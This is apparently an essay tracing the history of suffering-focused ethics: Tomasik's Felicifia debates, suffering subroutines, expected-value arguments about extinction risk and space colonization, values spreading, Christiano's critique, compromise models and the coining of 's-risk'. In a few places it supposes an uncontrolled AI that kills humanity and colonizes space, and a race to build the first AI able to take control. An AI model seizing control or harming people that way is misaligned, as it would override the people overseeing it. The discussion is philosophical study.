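He also changed his answer on option value. He still doubts that future people will do the right thing, but he no longer warns against waiting. He now says that waiting and learning more could plausibly benefit the winners enough for them to compensate the losers, and might leave everyone better off if people who want to reduce suffering received concessions in return.

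### Suffering subroutines after the thread

Tomasik returned to the idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), a conversation between a skeptic named Alice and a character named Brian. Alice sees no reason why the parts of an AI should feel anything. She says that sentience was useful to animals because they had to compete, whereas everything inside an AI would serve the same goal.

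Brian replies that the processes in a human brain may compete too, and that competition may not be necessary for consciousness anyway. He bases this on global workspace theory, according to which many unconscious processes in the brain work on incoming information at once and form coalitions that compete for attention. The winning coalition broadcasts its message to the whole brain, which uses it to learn and to choose what to do next, and the theory equates consciousness with this broadcast. Brian points out that news organizations and stock exchanges do something similar, and does not rule out that they are slightly conscious.

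He also gives an example closer to Shulman's original idea. An AI that wants to study string theory might create many research teams and give more computing power to those with the best results. Each success could bring a team either pleasure or temporary relief from constant discomfort. If both designs worked about equally well, humane concern could make a real difference. In the April 2011 thread, Hedonic Treader had wanted to know how far digital minds could run on rewards without punishment, and Brian does not know either.

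In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) used similar reasoning to argue that existing reinforcement learners had very small but nonzero moral importance. He thought this especially plausible if sentience comes in degrees. But he argued that even people who think a system is either conscious or not should give some probability to these programs having experiences that matter.

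He later widened the idea much further on his site Reducing Suffering, where he treats almost any part of a larger system as a subroutine with something like a goal. Suppose 20 processes write to the same part of a hard disk, one after another. If each has the goal of keeping its own data there, at least 19 are eventually frustrated. But if the goal is only that some data be there, all 20 succeed. Tomasik has no settled way of choosing between these descriptions, and he says he isn't sure how much he cares about such simple processes.

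If such processes do matter, even a paradise might contain a great deal of suffering. A simulated person could be blissfully happy while processes inside their brain, or in the computer running it, suffered without anyone knowing. Tomasik suggests that the total amount of computation might then be a better guide to future suffering than how humane a civilization is. People with humane motives could avoid the problem in the 2011 version if competition was weak, but he thinks this wider version may be impossible to avoid without giving up computation altogether.

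### Later arguments about whether the future is good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a detailed case for survival in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They argue that our descendants will tend to share the values that people today would hold after careful reflection, and will have the technology to act on them. They add that if humanity dies out, aliens, another intelligent species from Earth or an uncontrolled AI might colonize space instead, and might do it worse. The AI case matters for Tomasik's calculation because an AI that killed everyone could then colonize the galaxy, so human extinction would not necessarily leave space empty.

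They agree with Tomasik that option value is small. They think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make now.

Their conclusion also depends on how much happiness can make up for suffering. If enough happiness can always outweigh any suffering, then a world of very happy people is worse than some world where a huge number of people live in torment and enough others have lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A negative-leaning view with a finite exchange rate doesn't avoid it, because a high rate only increases the number of barely good lives required. To avoid it, one would have to say that no number of barely good lives can outweigh such torment.

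In a Sentience Institute survey of the arguments, Anthis notes that prioritizing extinction prevention depends on the future being highly positive in expectation. He argues that, to the extent this is doubtful, some resources should go towards improving the future, for example through work on AI safety or on widening the range of beings that people care about. Tomasik had reached a similar conclusion in 2012.

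This can be a good idea even for an optimist. In an example from Forethought's *Better Futures*, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it does, the future is 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk of extinction would gain 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 80% of the remaining 90%, or 72%. Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the extinction risk. If the future's value were instead −10%, eliminating the risk would lose 2%, while raising the value to zero would gain 8%.

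## The 2013 debate over preventing extinction, and the path to s-risk research

By March 2013 Tomasik thought space colonization would probably increase suffering, and some of his friends were working to prevent human extinction partly so that colonization could happen. In an essay on Felicifia that month he considered whether to oppose them. He would press a button to stop post-humans from colonizing the galaxy if he had to decide at once. But the people he was considering opposing were trying to prevent wars, pandemics and failures of government, and he thought their work might be acceptable even by his own standards.

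### The nuclear winter calculation

His reason was that most catastrophes would leave survivors. A civilization that rebuilt after a nuclear war might be more frightened, tribal and aggressive than ours. If it later colonized space, it might create far more suffering than a peaceful civilization would. He pointed out that past societies, which were poorer and more chaotic, were also crueler. He also expected the worst futures to be orders of magnitude worse than the typical bad one, so making them less likely could matter more than whether colonization happened at all.

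He illustrated this with the prevention of nuclear winter. He valued colonization at −0.4 on average, from a 70% chance of −1 and a 30% chance of +1, and then guessed four more numbers:

- There is a 0.004 chance that a nuclear winter permanently halts technological progress.
- For every such case there are about 40 nuclear wars that do great damage but let technology recover, which gives them a probability of 0.16.
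- A future without nuclear destruction is 5% less barbaric than one with it.
- The chance that humans colonize space is 0.2.

Preventing nuclear war then has a value of

(−0.4)(0.004) + (0.16 × 0.05)(0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0.

The first term is the harm of allowing a colonization that nuclear winter would have stopped, and the second is the benefit of a more humane colonization. Tomasik admitted that he had "rigged the numbers" to balance, though he found them plausible. He defended the 5% by pointing to extreme cases. The figure would be right, for example, if a nuclear war had a 5% chance of making the future twice as bad, or a 0.5% chance of making it 11 times as bad.

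There is a mistake in the first term. Avoiding a permanent halt to technology doesn't guarantee colonization, which on his own assumption has only a 0.2 chance of happening. The first term therefore needs the 0.2 as well:

(−0.4)(0.004)(0.2) + (0.16 × 0.05)(0.2) = −0.00032 + 0.0016 = +0.00128.

The 0.2 is now in both terms, so it no longer affects the sign. On these numbers, preventing nuclear war is good if it makes the future more than 1% less barbaric.

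This helps his argument, but the margin is smaller than the gap between 5% and 1% suggests. Tomasik noted that if Darwinian forces took over, it would hardly matter how humane people had been. Suppose it matters in only a quarter of futures, which is about the minimum chance he gave to a singleton. The 5% then shrinks to 1.25%, barely above the 1% threshold. He was also not certain that stability makes people kinder. Many of the negative-leaning utilitarians he knew had been through severe trauma or depression, and he didn't think this was a coincidence. He still guessed that social disruption does more harm than good, because people busy saving themselves have little time to think about others.

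The argument is weaker for disasters that would probably kill everyone if they happened, such as a physics accident. It is also hard to apply to AI. Tomasik remained unsure whether a friendly AI would be better than a paperclip maximizer. The paperclip maximizer might have fewer scruples about extortion or sentient simulations, but a simple one might stop after turning the solar system into paperclips, whereas a friendly AI could go on to create lab universes. He concluded only that MIRI's work was "at least not very negative in expectation".

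On 19 March he wrote in a note at the top of the essay that, after reading more, he was less convinced by his own argument and more worried that people working to prevent extinction were causing astronomical amounts of suffering on balance.

### A worry about recruitment

Two days later, Tomasik (2013) published *How to not support extinction-risk reduction*, which he had written for a private strategy forum of negative and negative-leaning utilitarians. It addressed a worry Mannino and Gloor had raised a few weeks earlier, that if preventing extinction was bad enough, bringing people into effective altruism could be harmful because many of them would go on to work on preventing extinction.

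In an addition to the earlier essay, Tomasik had guessed that of every four recruits, three might take the more optimistic side and one might favor reducing suffering. If so, recruitment does net harm unless the fourth recruit does more than three times as much good as each of the other three does harm. He now thought the value of promoting effective altruism might be close to zero, and wondered whether to recommend the careers charity 80,000 Hours to his friends less often. Promoting animal charities seemed safer, since few of their supporters were interested in extinction.

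Mannino had since suggested that even warnings about future suffering might backfire, because people who had never thought about space colonization might decide they wanted it. Tomasik considered this less likely, arguing that people who read *1984* do not come away thinking about the wonderful things one could do with telescreens.

He joked about hiding under a rock for a few years until he had worked it all out, but he proposed looking for support among people who already knew about extinction risk, for example at MIRI or on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Talking to them would create few new supporters of colonization, and some might share his values.

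Hedonic Treader replied that it would be easier to convince people to reduce the worst forms of suffering than to convince them that life should go extinct. Arepo feared a movement whose members spent their money undoing each other's work, and proposed a "gentleman's agreement" in which both sides would move equal resources to something both considered good. Tomasik liked the idea but thought it would be harder to verify than an agreement between two countries to destroy warheads, because nobody can easily confirm what a charity would otherwise have done. Hedonic Treader suggested open accounts and public donations to a charity chosen by both sides, and Tomasik thought this could plausibly work.

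Tomasik gave a 25–30% probability that even negative utilitarians should support preventing extinction. He also thought it was quite feasible to persuade 3% of the people working to prevent extinction to work on improving the future instead.

In May, Arepo objected that Tomasik was switching too freely between being neutral about extinction risk and wanting to increase it. There is no point in paying people not to oppose you if they were never going to oppose you. Tomasik's side would therefore have something to offer in such a deal only if it was otherwise prepared to work against human survival, or if it could help the other side in some other way.

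### The mathematics of values spreading

In an essay he first posted to Felicifia as *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, Tomasik also argued that people who wanted a happy future should often prioritize spreading their values over preventing extinction. His example was utilitronium, matter arranged for maximum wellbeing, which is much the same as Shulman's hedonium. Some classical utilitarians would like to fill the universe with it, but most people think such a universe would be boring or worthless.

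Suppose N people are competing to shape the future, and U of them want utilitronium. Let P be the probability that humans colonize space. To a supporter, a universe full of utilitronium is worth 1, and both an empty universe and an ordinary human one are worth roughly 0. If every competitor has an equal chance of getting their way, the expected value of the future is

P × U/N.

Work on preventing extinction increases P by X percent, and values spreading increases U by Y percent. Since the two factors are multiplied, a 1% increase in either does the same amount of good, and a donor should choose whichever is easier to raise. Tomasik thought that an extinction charity with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1. A utilitronium charity of the same size might manage a Y of 1, 5 or 10, because it is easy to increase a tiny group by a few percent. If the group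 already had 50 million supporters, 50,000 converts would increase it by only 0.1%.

This assumes that ordinary futures are worth almost nothing to the utilitarian. If an ordinary future is worth E, the value of extinction work relative to values spreading is approximately

(X/Y) × [1 + E/(U/N)].

Tomasik tried an E of 1/10,000, with 5,000 supporters among 500 million competitors. The bracket is then 11, so a charity that raised P by 0.1% would do as much good as one that won 55 converts. That still favors values spreading. But if E is 1/100, meaning an ordinary future is worth a hundredth as much as utilitronium, the bracket is 1,001, and the second charity would have to double the movement to match the first. Tomasik thought E was probably below a thousandth. Someone who cares about friendship, art or knowledge as well as pleasure could easily put it far higher, and for them the argument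 for values spreading fails.

The model also works only if values last, because U is the number of supporters in the far future, and people who convert now may have no successors who agree with them. Tomasik saw some chance that a singleton would lock its values in permanently, or that powers in separate regions of space would each preserve their own. Given his own values, he did not know whether he wanted this to happen.

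On the forum, Arepo broadly agreed but thought "values spreading" was too narrow, because anything that improves life if humanity survives would count. That could include a habit that passes from person to person, and Arepo wondered whether the first person to hold a door open for someone had done more good than anyone else in history. Tomasik replied that people already like having doors held open for them, whereas utilitronium needs advocates. Hedonic Treader advised them to avoid the word "utilitronium" and talk instead about simulated people doing things they love.

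Tomasik was not advocating utilitronium himself. He said he cared more about preventing awful experiences. The same reasoning supported his own plan to spread concern for wild animals and artificial minds, and it would equally support an egoist who wanted more copies of himself or anyone who wanted a universe full of cheesecake.

### Christiano's reply and the turn to cooperation

If everyone followed this advice, each group would push its own values and nobody would work on the survival they all wanted. Tomasik had considered this objection and thought it weak, because most people would keep trying to stay alive anyway.

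Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered him on 13 June in *Against moral advocacy* (2013). He doubted that people could change society's values in the long term, but mainly argued that it would not be particularly desirable even if they could. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* summarizes the reasoning: if one group spreads its values, others will spread opposing ones, and there may be no net change. Christiano has also guessed that persuading another 10% of the world to share his values would increase the value of the future by less than 1% through its effect on far-future values. If that guess is right, Tomasik's example would require more than 550 converts instead of 55.

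Baumann, who wants to reduce suffering and wrote for the institute that Tomasik helped start, is not persuaded that advocacy is zero-sum. He points out that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, and that nobody is trying to minimize total welfare. He also distinguishes giving people arguments, which helps them work out what they believe, from promoting one's own side. I think this answers the strongest form of Christiano's objection, though advocates will usually believe they are giving arguments when their opponents think they are promoting their side.

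Tomasik resisted Christiano's arguments at first but then largely accepted them. The values-spreading essay now opens with a note in which he disagrees with the parts that encourage "defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas".

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) gives the example of two clubs that promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, at a university fair. Each club can either help organize the fair, which brings both clubs 10 new members, or improve its own booth, which brings it 15 and its rival none. Each club values a new member of its own at +1 and a new member of its rival at −1/2.

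| | Vi helps with the fair | Vi improves its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps with the fair | Emacs 10, Vi 10 | Emacs −2.5, Vi 20 |
| Emacs improves its booth | Emacs 20, Vi −2.5 | Emacs 7.5, Vi 7.5 |

Emacs gains 10 by choosing its own booth, whatever Vi does, and the same is true for Vi. But if both clubs choose their own booths, they get 7.5 each instead of the 10 they could have had. The values-spreading essay had recommended the booth. If the fair takes place every year, however, a club that behaves selfishly can expect its rival to do the same next time, so cooperation is often the better choice.

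Tomasik (2013) applied this kind of thinking to the future in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, first written on 26 July, six weeks after Christiano's post. He imagined deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature with all its suffering, racing animal welfarists to build the first AI able to take control. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the two sides care most about different things. The ecologists might not much mind losing insects, and might accept robot animals that did not suffer when eaten. A compromise could then be worth about 60 to each side.

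He also worked through a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. He supposed that if a deal gives the welfarists a value of w, the ecologists could get 100 − w²/100. A standard rule from the mathematician John Nash selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. That deal gives the welfarists about 34, up from 20, and the ecologists about 88, up from 80.

With the same formula, a group with a 1% chance of winning would go from 1 to about 6, while the majority would go from 99 to about 99.6. Compromise should therefore appeal to a small movement like Tomasik's, but it may be hard to get. The majority gains so little that negotiating and enforcing the deal might not be worth the effort.

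Tomasik wrote that the essay "draws heavily from the ideas of Carl Shulman", and that Christiano's writings had also influenced him. He credited Shulman with pointing out that risk aversion encourages cooperation. Someone who would be satisfied with one immortal copy of herself should much prefer a guaranteed small share of the universe to a tiny chance of owning all of it. Someone who thinks a mind twice as large is four times as valuable should prefer to gamble, because to them a 50% chance of the whole universe is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half.

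In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik used these ideas to argue against fighting colonization. He expected that someone would develop the technology whatever he did, and that stopping them would take extreme measures. He concluded that those who want to reduce suffering should let others spread into space in return for safeguards, such as not taking wildlife along. They should not be the first to defect, he argued, but could withdraw their cooperation for a time if the other side ignored their concerns. He also suggested that the two sides redirect donations that would otherwise offset each other to a shared project, which is essentially Arepo's gentleman's agreement. Toby Ord had proposed the same thing in 2008 for charities on opposite sides of the abortion and gun control debates.

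Tomasik's forecast had hardly changed, and he still thought space colonization more likely than not to increase suffering. But he had changed his mind about what to do. The weak point in his case for cooperation is that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma benefits the players mainly when they expect to meet again. He conceded that a race to control the first powerful AI would be a single round, but hoped that the many smaller dealings before it would build enough trust.

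### From the forum to an institute

Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, which opened in 2013 as a think tank on how to reduce suffering in the far future. The institute, since renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, now hosts *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, along with the essays on compromise and on being nice to other value systems.

The term "s-risk" came later. David Althaus and Gloor used it in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which the institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, dates to September 2016. They defined s-risks as risks of events that would cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". In a footnote, they say that Tomasik "essentially coined the term", citing his essay on astronomical future suffering. That essay contains the idea and most of the words, but Althaus and Gloor supplied the short name and the definition,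 for which later writers cite them.

Their essay has much in common with the Felicifia debates. They compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, and say it is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than one's exchange rate between the two. Some prominent effective altruists had privately put the expected ratio at a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor thought far too high. They also recommend cooperating with people who want to prevent extinction. In a footnote, they say that work on global stability may improve both the chance of survival and the quality of the future, much as Tomasik did with his nuclear winter example. They add that disaster shelters might instead help humanity survive into a worse future.

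When Louis Francini announced his archive of Felicifia in 2020, he wrote that concepts including s-risks were "developed and refined" there. This is fair if he meant the ideas. Members had argued since 2011 about whether colonization would multiply suffering, and one of those threads became the essay that Althaus and Gloor cite. But the forum had stopped accepting new users almost two years before Althaus and Gloor published their definition of s-risks. The ideas also took shape elsewhere. Tomasik was already worrying about simulated torture in his 2008 interview, the recruitment piece came from a private forum, and Christiano replied on his own blog. Althaus and Gloor say they are particularly indebted to Shulman and Bostrom for helping to identify s-risks.

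### What later writers kept

In 2017 a speaker from the institute introduced s-risks at an effective altruism conference in Boston. The full title of the talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), calls them "the worst existential risks", which is rather loose because an s-risk need not be an existential risk.

The institute later published Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which keeps the 2016 definition and sorts the risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of large projects, agential ones involve deliberate harm, and natural ones occur without anyone's involvement. Most of Tomasik's 2011 scenarios would be incidental, because the people in them who spread wildlife or run simulations are not trying to hurt anyone. He had mentioned sadism and extortion only briefly, in 2013.

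A narrower form of values spreading also survived Christiano's criticism. Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, argues for getting people to care about more kinds of sentient beings, which he describes as one kind of values spreading. He thanks both Tomasik and Shulman for feedback. Unlike Tomasik, he says his exchange rate is about the same as the optimists'. He expects the far future to be close to neutral because he thinks powerful beings may go on using weaker ones for labor, experiments and entertainment.

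In March 2025 the EA Forum held a debate week on whether to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Much of its symposium covered questions that had been discussed on Felicifia in 2013. One contributor argued that there is a huge latent demand for preventing extinction. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. The contributor argued that hardly anyone would pay to ensure that distant galaxies are put to good use, so work on that would probably stay neglected. Tomasik had made the same argument for values spreading, without the dollar figures. Others doubted that a figure meant for small safety decisions was much use in thinking about extinction.

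Another contributor described attempts to change humanity's long-term course as, roughly, "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, which is close to Christiano's complaint. Participants also disagreed about whether a permanent lock-in of values was more likely this century than extinction. Tomasik's case for spreading values had depended on a similar lock-in, because otherwise the converts' values might not last.

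These resemblances do not show that anyone in the symposium was drawing on Tomasik. The same goes for the *Better Futures* essays that Forethought published that August, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues for improving the futures in which we survive. People can reach that conclusion just by noticing that survival is not enough.
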